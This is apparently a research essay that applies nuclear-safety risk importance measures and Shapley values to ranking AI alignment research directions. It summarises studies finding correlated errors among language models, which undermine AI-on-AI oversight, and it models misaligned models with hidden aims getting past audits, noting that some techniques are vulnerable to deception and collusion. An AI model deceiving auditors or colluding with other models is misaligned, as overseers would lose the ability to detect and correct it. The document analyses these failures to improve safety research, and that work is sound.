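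The other response is to work on the shared weakness itself, which Dung and Mai also recommend. They call generalisation from alignment training one of the most pressing research areas because it affects six of the seven techniques. They also argue for political action to make developers more willing to pay for safety and to influence how fast capabilities advance. Weighing such options against each other involves choosing whole sets of directions.

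The analysis is theoretical, and the paper calls it "highly exploratory and uncertain". It assigns no probabilities to the failure modes, so it doesn't show how correlated any two techniques' failures are. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deceptive models might still fail on different ones. The paper's table and text are also inconsistent on some entries. The table lists IDA as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The text counts extreme capabilities as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks this as "unclear". The paper doesn't cover monitoring or safety evaluations, so it gives no estimate of how often an audit would fail together with the training it is meant to check.

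### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have measured dependence more directly in another kind of safeguard, the use of one AI model to check another. If both models tend to make the same mistakes, the checker will approve many answers it should reject.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA for multiple-choice questions:

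CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, their CAPA is about 0.5, where zero means no more agreement than chance.

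They applied the measure to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for the judged models' accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice questions (51% versus 41%). Across 12 pairs of models, weak-to-strong training improved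 the stronger model more on tasks where its supervisor's mistakes differed more from its own.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found that among more than 350 models, the more accurate ones had more correlated errors, even after the analysis allowed for shared developers. In one dataset of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

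Neither chance baseline accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. This hardly matters for a single pair of models, because a question that misleads both is a shared cause of failure like any other. But the choice of remedy depends heavily on it, because swapping in a checker from another developer will not help if the question misleads every model.

Two studies from 2026 try to separate these explanations by using other models' answers to estimate how hard each question is or how tempting its wrong options are. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from six families and still found excess shared errors, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judges were also more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose errors resembled their own. *Inferred Generative-Process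 Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. To estimate how different two models are, it used how well their ordinary written answers compress together, after adjusting for the characters each uses. The chance-corrected rate of shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Real differences between models therefore seem to reduce shared failure, though they do not eliminate it.

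Adding more models is a weak remedy by itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. Confidence may not help identify shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, but in a sample of only 46 questions.

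Giving less weight to checkers that resemble each other or the model under test has achieved little so far. Kuai and colleagues report that it raised the accuracy of a three-judge panel from 84.7% under majority voting to 88.2%, but weighting the judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%.

Almost all of this evidence comes from exam-style questions with known answers. It gives good reason to doubt that two models fail independently, but it is not enough to estimate how often two overseers would both miss sabotage. There is also some evidence about safety techniques themselves. Researchers proposed unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Goel and colleagues cite later work that found the two functionally similar, so a developer that uses both may have less protection than two separate layers would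 provide.

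## How is the importance of a whole group of events measured?

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) and risk achievement worth (RAW) both extend to groups. Instead of changing one event's probability, the analyst sets every event in the group to 0 or to 1 together and recomputes the risk. Group FV is the fraction of risk that disappears when none of the events can happen. Group RAW is the factor by which risk rises when all of them are certain. (One formula in Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, subtracts the present risk first, which makes group RAW lower by one.)

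In the three-event example, audit failure (A) and tool failure (T) each have an FV of 0.167, but the pair has an FV of 1 because every catastrophe requires at least one of them. The pair's RAW is 1.04, the same as for either event alone.

FV shows that the two repairs are complements and RAW does not, because FV makes the events impossible while RAW makes them certain. An OR gate joins A and T, so either failure alone defeats the audit. Preventing the catastrophe therefore takes both repairs, but once A is certain, making T certain as well changes nothing. RAW also makes a smaller change, because both probabilities are already 0.8. It raises each by only 0.2, while FV lowers each by 0.8. As a result, the interaction is 0.064 when both events become impossible and only 0.004 in size when both become certain.

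An AND gate reverses the positions. If harm requires two independent safeguards to fail, each with probability 0.1, FV is 1 for each failure and for the pair, while RAW is 10 for each failure and 100 for the pair. Group FV should therefore guide decisions about what to improve, and group RAW decisions about which safeguards can safely get less attention.

For a pair of events, the group FV minus the sum of the two separate FVs gives their interaction under complete success, as a fraction of present risk. For A and T, the interaction is 1 − 0.333 = 0.667. For misalignment (M) and audit failure, it is 1 − 1.167 = −0.167, which is negative because the two are substitutes.

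### Why single scores do not determine the group's score

Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, reported that there is no simple relationship between the importance of single components and the importance of a group. Two events that each have an FV of 0.167 could have a group FV of 0.167 if an AND gate joins them, 0.333 if they belong to separate, improbable routes to harm, or 1, as in the three-event example. The single scores provide only a minimum, because a group's FV can't be lower than that of its highest-scoring member.

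Borgonovo gives two shortcuts for events under the same OR gate. The group's RAW equals the RAW of any member, and the group's FV is the sum of the members' FVs. The RAW shortcut holds for A and T, but the FV shortcut gives 0.333 instead of 1. The FV shortcut also fails under Borgonovo's own definition of FV, which uses cut sets, because A and T each score 0.833 and the sum is 1.667.

Adding up FV scores to get a group's importance works only when the events are rare. If a and t were both 0.001, each would have an FV of almost exactly 0.5 and the pair would have an FV of 1. Complementarity under an OR gate almost disappears at such low probabilities, because the two failures almost never occur together and repairing either one nearly always helps. Nuclear analysts mostly work with reliable equipment, so the shortcut introduces little error for them. It is much less accurate for an audit that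 usually fails for two reasons at once.

### How nuclear regulation deals with groups

The problem arose in practice when US regulators considered relaxing some of the special requirements on plant equipment, such as extra testing and quality assurance. Nobody could easily calculate how each requirement affected the frequency of serious accidents, so operators ranked components by importance and proposed relaxing the requirements on the lowest-ranked ones.

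The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed this approach at the NRC's request. It gave its February 2000 warning about groups of seemingly insignificant components because plants score components individually, although some decisions affect many at once. In the same letter, it criticised the cut-offs. Some applications ranked a component high if its FV exceeded 0.005 and its RAW exceeded 2, while others used different numbers, and nobody knew how any of these choices related to the frequency of core damage. Where possible, the committee preferred to calculate directly how each option would change that frequency. It noted that some operators had already replaced importance measures with top event prevention analysis, which works with whole combinations of components.

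In 2004 the NRC adopted a rule, 10 CFR 50.69, that lets operators relax requirements on low-ranked equipment. The rule, *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* (eCFR), requires operators to have reasonable confidence that any resulting increase in risk is small. They must also rank entire systems, not selected components within a system.

The industry's detailed method is in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), which the NRC described in a trial regulatory guide as an acceptable way to comply. The method treats even a single component as a group, because a component can fail in several ways and each is a separate basic event. In the guideline's example, a valve has six such events. Their FVs range from 0.00002 to 0.004, all below the cut-off of 0.005, but they add up to 0.0108, so the valve counts as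 potentially significant. For RAW, the guideline uses the highest value among the component's own failure modes instead of a sum. Events in which several components fail from a common cause have a separate RAW cut-off of 20.

After ranking the components, the analyst does a joint check by making all the low-ranked ones less reliable at the same time, for example by a factor of 3 to 5, and recomputing the risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute's reason for this check is that the original scores considered components individually, and a change in some components can alter the importance of others. In the pump system that Laitonen and Niemelä studied, making one pump ten times more reliable moved the valve next to it from the low-risk to the high-risk category under one set of cut-offs.

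A hypothetical example shows how much the joint check can add. A plant has fifty pairs of backup components, and each component fails with probability 0.01, independently of its partner. Each pair accounts for 0.4% of the plant's risk. Every component then has an FV of 0.004 and a RAW of 1.4, so all hundred rank low. If one component becomes five times as likely to fail, total risk rises by 1.6%. If all hundred do, each pair becomes 25 times as likely to fail, and total risk rises to 5.8 times its current level. Adding the hundred separate increases would give only 2.6 times.

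If the risk rises too much, the guideline suggests lowering the FV cut-off, perhaps to 0.0025, and ranking the components again. The choice of factor is the weak part of the check. According to an NRC transcript, the advisory committee thought an earlier draft gave a weak justification for a factor of five and asked for a better one. The 2005 version says the factor must not push risk past the regulator's limits. On its own, this condition seems to let analysts choose a factor that the plant will pass, but they must also consider whether monitoring could detect a deterioration of that size. If it could, the operator would notice the problem before the risk became unacceptable. The Nuclear Energy Institute also considers it extremely unlikely that a large group of components would deteriorate together, because repair programmes would respond to the first failures.

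An earthquake shakes everything in a plant at once. Kobayashi, Ohtori and colleagues (2024) consider Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) and risk achievement worth (RAW) insufficient for such hazards, so they proposed a measure for combinations of components in *Combination Importance Measure Considering Seismic Correlation*.

A research funder can use the joint check but has to calculate the effect of joint success instead of joint failure. In the three-event example, making both the audit plan and the tools certain to fail raises risk by only 4%, so under the regulatory version, neither would seem to need much attention. But success in both audit design and interpretability lowers risk by 62.5%, compared with 12.5% for either alone. A funder who has ranked directions one at a time could do one extra calculation, recomputing the risk on the assumption that everything below the cut-off succeeds.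 This does not identify which directions interact, but a large drop in risk would be a good reason to look further.

### An importance measure that adds up

Another approach is to define a measure for which group scores are always the sum of member scores. Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, did this with the differential importance measure (DIM). If every probability changes slightly, the total change in risk is approximately the sum of the changes due to each event, and an event's DIM is its share of that sum:

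DIM of event i = (∂R/∂xᵢ) dxᵢ / Σⱼ (∂R/∂xⱼ) dxⱼ.

Here xᵢ is the probability of event i, dxᵢ is the small change in it, and the sum in the denominator covers all the events. The shares of all events add up to 1. The analyst can score a group by adding its members' shares, without running the model again. According to Borgonovo, the same method works for a component with several failure modes.

The shares depend on the relative sizes of the small changes in probability. If every probability changes by the same amount, DIM is proportional to Birnbaum importance, and the shares in the three-event example are 0.96 for M and 0.02 each for A and T. If every probability changes by the same percentage, the shares are 0.75 for M and 0.125 each for A and T. Together, A and T therefore have a 4% share under the first assumption and 25% under the second.

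Because DIM is additive, it leaves out interactions. The next table compares the reductions in risk that result from cutting the probabilities of M, A and T by the same percentage. Under DIM, every entry in the last column would be 33%.

| Cut in each probability | M alone | A and T, separate reductions added | A and T together | Pair's joint reduction relative to M's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00096 | 0.00032 | 0.00033 | 34% |
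| 10% | 0.0096 | 0.0032 | 0.0038 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.048 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 67% |
| 100% | 0.096 | 0.032 | 0.096 | 100% |

At 1% the pair's interaction hardly matters, and DIM is a good guide. At 50% the pair removes twice as much risk as the sum of the separate reductions. Entering each direction's planned effects into the formula doesn't solve this. If m falls by 0.05 and a and t fall by 0.6 each, DIM gives audit design and interpretability together half the share it gives training. Yet together they would remove a quarter more risk than training (0.060 against 0.048).

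Birnbaum importance is harder to extend to groups. Borgonovo argues that it has no meaningful group version, because a partial derivative describes a change in only one probability at a time. The mixed derivative used for joint importance captures only the interaction. In *Mean Importance Measures for Groups of Events in Fault Trees*, Haskin, Huang and colleagues (1994) had earlier extended the derivative measure by assessing how much a group contributes to the gradient, the list of all first derivatives. Like any measure built from first derivatives, this one leaves out interactions. The paper also gives group versions of risk reduction and of variance reduction, which concerns uncertainty about the result. Haskin and colleagues applied the three measures to 14 accident sequences at the K Production Reactor and to its overall risk of fuel damage.

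Borgonovo also describes how some software can get a group score badly wrong. The software uses the rare-event approximation, which adds up cut-set probabilities, even when it sets some event probabilities to 1. For a component with three failure modes, making two of them certain gives a failure probability above 2. In the three-event example, the same approximation would give a risk of 0.2 with A and T both certain, although the probability of a misaligned model is only 0.1.

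### Which research belongs in one group?

In alignment research, a group could be a field, such as interpretability, or a package that crosses fields, such as tools, audit design and the training of auditors. A field's score is how far risk would fall if its work succeeded while everyone else carried on as now. An institute that employs only interpretability researchers would want to know this. A package's score is how far a coordinated programme could reduce risk, which matters more to a funder who can pay for all the parts.

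The grouping also affects whether anyone notices the complementarity. All three directions together remove 0.078 of risk, but this total compares very differently with the sum of the groups' separate values, depending on how the analyst divides them:

| Groups | Value of each group alone | Sum | Joint value minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training; audit design; interpretability | 0.048; 0.012; 0.012 | 0.072 | +0.006 |
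| Training and audit design; interpretability | 0.054; 0.012 | 0.066 | +0.012 |
| Training; audit design and interpretability | 0.048; 0.060 | 0.108 | −0.030 |

With three separate groups, the directions look almost independent, because the strong complementarity between audit design and interpretability nearly cancels out their overlap with training. When training and audit design are grouped, perhaps because the same developer does both, interpretability complements them. In the last row, audit design and interpretability form one group, which is clearly a substitute for training. Their complementarity now shows up only as a high value for that group.

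A group that leaves out one necessary part can be as misleading as a single direction. Suppose, for this example only, that the audit also fails if the auditors don't know how to use the tools, and that this also has a probability of 0.8. The risk rises to 0.0992. Reducing a and t to 0.2 now lowers the risk by only 0.012, because most audits still fail for lack of trained auditors. Reducing all three probabilities to 0.2 lowers it by 0.050. A funder who tried tools and audit design together and saw little benefit might wrongly conclude that the package doesn't work.

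Making groups larger to be safe doesn't solve the problem either. Adding an event never lowers a group's FV, and any group that contains M already has an FV of 1. Adding audit design to training therefore leaves the FV unchanged and raises the value of the planned work only from 0.048 to 0.054. A useful test is whether a group's score exceeds the sum of its members' scores. The group of A and T passes, scoring 1 against a sum of 0.333, while the group of M and A fails, scoring 1 against 1.167. The test covers only the reduction in risk, not the cost, which is usually higher for a larger package.

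The rule that nuclear operators must rank whole systems suggests a way to choose the group. The Nuclear Energy Institute explains that safety functions belong mainly to systems, so someone who looks only at selected components can overlook what they do together. It adds that system boundaries need particular care when a function involves several systems, and that they should match those in the risk model. An alignment audit's function is to expose a hidden aim before release, and this depends on work from several fields. The natural group is everything that has to go right for the audit to succeed, which in the fault tree means all the events under the same OR gate.

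Such a group has a single value, which its members can't each claim in full. If the interpretability team and the audit designers each reported the full 0.060 as the value of their own work, the total would be 0.120, more than the entire risk of 0.096.

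## How much of a joint gain belongs to each direction?

If training, audit design and interpretability all succeed, risk in the three-event example falls by 0.078. Dividing that reduction among the three directions starts with arithmetic, which separates the effect of each direction alone from the effects of combinations. The next step is to decide how much credit each direction gets for the combined effects, and people still disagree about how to do this.

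### Splitting a change exactly

Borgonovo and Smith prove that risk in a standard engineering model is always multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each event probability when the others are held fixed. Any change in risk therefore splits exactly into one term for each event whose probability changes, one for each pair of such events, one for each triple, and so on.

The sum of derivatives gives the exact change here, because differentiating twice with respect to the same probability gives zero. For most functions, such a sum only approximates a large change. The series also stops at the largest product in the formula, which is the triple mat, since R = m(a + t − at) = ma + mt − mat.

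An analyst can find every term by subtraction. A pair's term is its joint reduction minus the two single reductions, as before. The triple's term is the full reduction minus all the single and pair terms.

| Term | Calculation | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| M | | 0.048 |
| A | | 0.012 |
| T | | 0.012 |
| M and A | 0.054 − 0.048 − 0.012 | −0.006 |
| M and T | 0.054 − 0.048 − 0.012 | −0.006 |
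| A and T | 0.060 − 0.012 − 0.012 | +0.036 |
| M, A and T | 0.078 − 0.072 − 0.024 | −0.018 |
| Total | | 0.078 |

The triple term is large because training changes how well audit design and interpretability work together. Their complementarity is 0.036 before any training work and falls to 0.018 once training has halved m, and the triple term is the difference between these values. Without it, the predicted reduction would be 0.072 + 0.024 = 0.096, which is the entire risk.

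If the formula never multiplies two events' probabilities together, their interaction term is zero whatever the numbers, and so is the term for any larger combination that includes both. Borgonovo and Smith use this to rule out some interactions in advance. Their models add up the risks from separate initiating events, the events that start an accident. The models never multiply the frequencies of two initiating events together, so work on one does not change the value of work on the other.

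### Added first, removed last, or averaged

A direction's first-order importance is the reduction it brings when nobody is pursuing the others. Its total-order importance is the reduction lost when it is removed from the full set, which equals the sum of all the terms that involve it. Total-order importance is 0.048 − 0.006 − 0.006 − 0.018 = 0.018 for training and 0.012 + 0.036 − 0.006 − 0.018 = 0.024 for audit design.

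The two scores rank the directions in opposite orders. Training is worth four times as much as audit design when each is added first, but only three quarters as much when each is added after the other two have succeeded. With no other work under way, almost every misaligned model gets past the audit, so preventing misalignment is very valuable. Once the other two directions have succeeded, the audit catches most misaligned models, so preventing misalignment adds less. Audit design, by contrast, does little until the tools are good.

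Neither score divides the joint gain. The first-order scores add up to 0.072 and the total-order scores to 0.066, and both sums miss 0.078.

The directions' Shapley values add up to the total reduction. Lloyd Shapley proposed the measure in 1953 as a way to divide the value of a game among its players. A direction's Shapley value is the average reduction it brings when the directions are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

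| Order | Credit to M | Credit to A | Credit to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, A, T | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| M, T, A | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| A, M, T | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| A, T, M | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| T, M, A | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| T, A, M | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| Average | 0.036 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Every row sums to 0.078, so the averages must too. For n directions the formula is

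Shapley value of i = (1/n) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, s),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out direction i, s is the number of directions in S, and C(n − 1, s) is the number of such sets of that size. With three directions, being first and being last each get a weight of one third. The two cases in which a direction comes second get one sixth each.

The Shapley value is quicker to calculate once the exact terms are known. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) proves that the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members. Training therefore gets 0.048 − 0.003 − 0.003 − 0.006 = 0.036. Audit design gets 0.012 + 0.018 − 0.003 − 0.006 = 0.021, where 0.018 is half of the 0.036 it shares with interpretability.

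| Score | M | A | T | Sum | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.072 | What would this direction achieve if nobody did the rest? |
| Total-order | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.066 | What would the full programme lose without it? |
| Shapley | 0.036 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.078 | How can the joint gain be shared without counting anything twice? |

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a joint gain that meets four requirements. The shares must sum to the total gain. Two directions that add the same amount to every group must get the same share. A direction that never adds anything to any group must get nothing. If two games are added together, each direction's shares must add as well, so a direction that lowers two separate risks gets the sum of its shares in each.

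These requirements are reasonable for dividing a prize, but they don't account for how hard the work was or how much time and money it took. Audit design and interpretability each get 0.018 from their interaction, even if one took a month and the other took ten years.

The shares also depend on how the analyst measures risk. *Interactions and computer experiments* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2022) uses earlier statisticians' term "removable" for an interaction that disappears when the output is rescaled. Taking the logarithm of risk removes every interaction that involves training, just as the ratio scale did. On the log scale, training gets 41% of the credit and audit design and interpretability get 29% each, compared with 46% and 27% each in absolute terms. No single scale removes all the interactions in this example, because that would require every pair to interact in the same direction.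 Training and audit design are substitutes, while audit design and interpretability are complements.

### Two model runs per event

Calculating every interaction among n events takes 2ⁿ runs of the risk model, one for each combination. First-order scores take only n + 1 runs, one with every probability at its present value and one for each event changed alone.

Total-order scores take the same number of model runs as first-order scores. The analyst does one run with every probability at its new value, then n further runs, each with one event put back to its old value. The difference between the first run and each later one is that event's total-order score, which includes all of its interactions without calculating any of them separately. *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) explains this as a symmetry. An event's total-order score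 for a change is its first-order score for the reverse change, with the sign switched.

Calculating both sets of scores for n events takes 2n + 2 runs. That is eight runs for three events, the same as running every combination, but only 42 for 20 events, instead of 1,048,576. The 2009 paper applied the method to a reactor accident in which the core loses its coolant through a large leak, and found that rankings with and without interactions differed considerably.

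Subtracting an event's first-order score from its total-order score gives the part due to interactions. This is a net figure, so positive and negative interactions can cancel, and it doesn't show which other events are involved. Suppose that training cut m to 0.025 instead of 0.05. Adding audit design first would then reduce risk by 0.012, and removing it from the full programme would increase risk by 0.012, so the difference is zero. But audit design would have an interaction of +0.036 with interpretability, −0.009 with training and −0.027 with both together.

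According to the 2009 paper, the method always detects interactions when raising an input always moves the output in the same direction. Risk here rises with each of the three probabilities, yet audit design still appears not to interact. An analyst would see from training's scores, 0.072 and 0.027, that some interaction exists. Audit design's Shapley value is 0.0165, higher than both of its other scores. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti prove that the Shapley value must lie between the other two scores when no term in the split is negative, but sets of research directions that include substitutes don't meet that condition.

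### Interactions in a model of a lunar mission

Borgonovo and Smith studied a NASA model of a crewed lunar mission, which can show how much interactions matter in a model built for real decisions. The example can't show this because it has only three events and invented numbers. The NASA model covers eight phases, from launch to landing back on Earth, and seven primary systems, such as propulsion, electric power and life support. About 150 fault trees describe how failures could lead to the loss of the mission or its crew.

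The full model has about 800 basic events, of which 393 remained after the software dropped combinations with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. Borgonovo and Smith then changed every input by an amount that reflected its uncertainty, which raised the risk, and calculated how much of the increase involved each event. This took 788 model runs and a few seconds on a personal computer.

Interactions made up at least 10% of the total-order score for 342 of the 393 events. The other 51 contributed almost entirely on their own. Seven of the ten most important events, including the top two, ranked there mainly because of interactions.

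| Basic event | Share of the risk increase when changed alone | Share including interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 0.34% | about 35% |
| 143 | 0.6% | about 33% |
| 374 | about 17% | about 17% |

A manager who changed one event at a time would have ranked event 374 first. Stopping its probability from rising would prevent about a sixth of the increase in risk, while doing the same for event 152 would prevent about a third, even though raising the probability of 152 alone has almost no effect. Borgonovo and Smith withheld the nature of the events for confidentiality, so outsiders can't tell what event 152 is or why it interacts so strongly. As an illustration, they suggest that if event 152 were an operator action, specific training might prevent the increase.

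Adding up the shares in the last column can overstate how much securing several events would prevent, because each interaction counts in full towards every event in it. If 152 and 143 get their scores from the same combination, securing both would prevent little more than securing one.

Borgonovo and Smith also sorted the events into 15 systems, few enough to calculate every interaction. That took 32,768 runs and about an hour. The largest single term was the interaction between systems 2 and 3, which exceeded the effect of any system alone. System 2 was involved in about 41% of the increase and system 3 in about 35%, though system 3 contributed little by itself. They found no significant interactions among three or more systems. Interactions among basic events were far more widespread than this might suggest, because grouping hides interactions between events in the same system.

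All these figures describe increases in risk, and the interaction can be different for reductions. Suppose two backup safeguards each fail independently with probability 0.1 and harm occurs only if both fail, so the risk is 0.01. If both probabilities rise to 0.2, the risk rises to 0.04. Each rise alone would add 0.01, and the interaction adds another 0.01. If both probabilities instead drop to zero, the risk falls by 0.01. Either drop alone would have achieved this, so the improvements are substitutes.

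Borgonovo and Smith prove the general rule that when every change is reversed, terms with an odd number of events switch sign and terms with an even number keep theirs. Systems 2 and 3 amplify each other's deterioration, so improvements to them would probably be substitutes. This fits the paper's advice that fixing the reliability of either system would make their interaction disappear. The lunar study is therefore good evidence that one-at-a-time scores can mislead in a real model, but it doesn't support the idea that improvements are usually complements.

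### When are changes small enough to ignore interactions?

Interactions matter less as changes get smaller, and Borgonovo and Smith base a test on this. The analyst starts with tiny changes, calculates the first-order and total-order scores, and finds what fraction of each total comes from interactions. The analyst then repeats this with larger changes until the fraction exceeds a chosen limit for at least one event. For changes smaller than that, one-at-a-time scores are good enough.

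For the lunar model, they set the limit at 10% and scaled the changes with the error factor, a common engineering measure of uncertainty equal to the ratio of a probability's 95th percentile to its median. They tried 14 error factors from 1.001 to 12, and the model passed the limit at 1.01. For event 152, interactions outweighed the individual effect once the error factor exceeded 1.7.

With the lognormal distribution that the model uses, an error factor of 1.01 puts the 95th percentile only about 2% above the 5th. The paper also expresses the limit as an average change of 0.004 in the probability of a basic event, but this figure is doubtful. The printed formula gives the change as twice the error factor times the median, whereas the correct gap between the two percentiles is the median times the difference between the error factor and its reciprocal. If Borgonovo and Smith used the formula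 as printed, the true limit is about a hundred times smaller than 0.004, and interactions matter at even smaller changes than they say.

The same test works on audit design and interpretability. If a and t fall by the same amount d and m is unchanged, interaction accounts for d/(0.2 + d) of each direction's total-order score. This fraction reaches 10% when d is about 0.022, and it is 75% at the planned fall of 0.6. A funder could therefore ignore the interaction for improvements of one or two percentage points, but hardly for a research programme meant to transform audits.

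### The dispute over dividing credit

Philanthropists have argued about Shapley values for reasons that also apply to research funding. Effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, usually measure a donor's impact counterfactually, by how much worse the world would be without that donor. When everyone else takes part, this measure is total-order importance. In *Shapley values*, a widely discussed forum post, Sempere (2019) argued that the counterfactual measure fails when several people contribute, and recommended Shapley values instead.

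In one of his examples, Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently. If either had been absent, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, which leaves the invention credited to neither of them. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

Counterfactual credits can also add up to more than the total benefit. Suppose that Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One large project needs both donations and produces 15 units of benefit. Two smaller projects need one donation each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both give to the large project, all 15 units depend on each of them, so together they can claim 30. If they fund the two small projects, each can claim only 10, but the total benefit is 20. A donor who wants the most counterfactual credit may therefore prefer the worse outcome. With Shapley credit, each donor gets 7.5 for the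 large project and 10 for a small one, so a donor who wants the most credit would prefer the better outcome.

Sempere also claimed that if all donors maximise their own Shapley value per dollar, they maximise the total good done per dollar, and he offered what he called an informal proof. Another post, *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate.

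Critics reply that the rule leads to bad choices once somebody has committed. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the large project, Alice's donation will produce 15 units there and 10 elsewhere. She still gets more Shapley credit for donating elsewhere, but doing so would waste Bob's money. Counterfactual reasoning leads to the right choice here, and also when Bob has funded a small project, because Alice then adds 10 units by funding the other small project and nothing by giving half the cost of the large one. The problem in the original story is a lack of coordination, since two donors who can talk to each other only need to compare the 15 units from the large project with the 20 from the two small ones.

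The three-event example contradicts Sempere's general claim. Suppose two funders can each pay for one direction, and that a second grant for the same direction adds nothing. If each maximises its own Shapley value, both choose training:

| Other funder's choice | Own Shapley value from M | From A | From T |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| A | 0.045 | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| T | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.006 |

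Training gives the most credit in every row, so both funders back it and risk falls by only 0.048. If they instead maximised their counterfactual impact, adjusting to each other's choices, one would end up backing audit design and the other interpretability. Neither would then switch, because each adds 0.048 where it is and would add only 0.042 by moving to training. Risk would fall by 0.060, the most that two directions can achieve. Maximising counterfactual impact works better than maximising credit here but can work worse in Sempere's story, so neither rule is safe for funders who act separately.

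One repair is to treat existing commitments as fixed and calculate Shapley values only for the decisions still open. If only one decision is open, its Shapley value equals its counterfactual impact, as Sempere notes for the case of a single agent. A second repair is for funders to coordinate so closely that they act as one agent, which also makes the two values equal, so both repairs work by removing the need for Shapley values.

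Defenders answer that funders are rarely in either position, because they react to each other over many years and can't assume that everyone else's choices are final. Sempere worries about a donor who waits until others have paid and then claims the entire benefit for the last contribution. That risk is a good reason to agree on how to share credit before starting, especially if future funding depends on that credit, but the agreed share still isn't a forecast of what more money would achieve.

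In Sempere's example, saving a life takes a charity, an organisation that evaluates charities, a philosopher who popularises giving, and a donor with $5,000. All four are necessary, so the donor's counterfactual impact is one life, but the donor's Shapley value is a quarter of a life. Using the Shapley value raises the cost of saving a life from $5,000 to $20,000. Sempere defends the higher figure by arguing that saving another life would require all four steps again. But an existing evaluation or book can also guide the next donor, so the next life might cost much closer to $5,000. Research is similar, because other people can use a published method without paying to develop it again.

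Shapley values also depend on how the analyst divides up the participants. In another of Sempere's invented examples, an Indian state of 10 million people spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of them. A small charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and the rate rises to 35%. Under the Shapley value, the charity gets credit for half of the extra 500,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the analyst counts the government as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's credit drops to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each, even though its work and results are the same. A donor deciding whether to pay for the reminders when the clinics are already running would get 500,000 extra vaccinations at $0.20 each.

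The same thing happens to research teams. If audit design and interpretability merge into one team, their combined Shapley value rises from 0.042 to 0.045 and training's falls from 0.036 to 0.033, even though everyone does the same work as before.

The useful figure for deciding what to fund next is how much a direction would reduce risk beyond what current work already achieves. If audit design has gone ahead, interpretability would remove another 0.048 of risk and training only 0.042, so interpretability should come next, even though training has the highest Shapley value. If training has gone ahead instead, audit design and interpretability would each remove only another 0.006 alone, but 0.030 together. No fixed score for each direction can capture both situations, so choosing a whole set is a separate problem.

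Dividing credit with the Shapley value requires a lot of information. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that the usual methods of assessing charities rest on an assumption about the size of benefits that is often false. They accept that the Shapley value could in principle give accurate estimates where benefits come in jumps, but say that it needs far more information than anyone has in aid work. For three research directions, an analyst must know the risk under eight combinations, and for ten directions under 1,024. A risk model can calculate all of these from a few probabilities, and if there are too many orders in which the directions could be added, sampling some of them gives an approximation. The results are still only as good as the model's structure and the judgments in it. If an analyst wrongly joined A and T with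 an AND gate, the total would be wrong even though the Shapley values still added up to it.

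## Does interpretability make audits and evaluations work better?

In the three-event example, audit design and interpretability are complements because the invented model was built to make them so. Testing whether real tools and audits are also complements requires an experiment with four conditions: better tools alone, a better audit plan alone, both, and neither.

An audit in the three-event example succeeds with probability (1 − a)(1 − t), which gives these rates:

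| | Present tools | Better tools |
|---|---|---|
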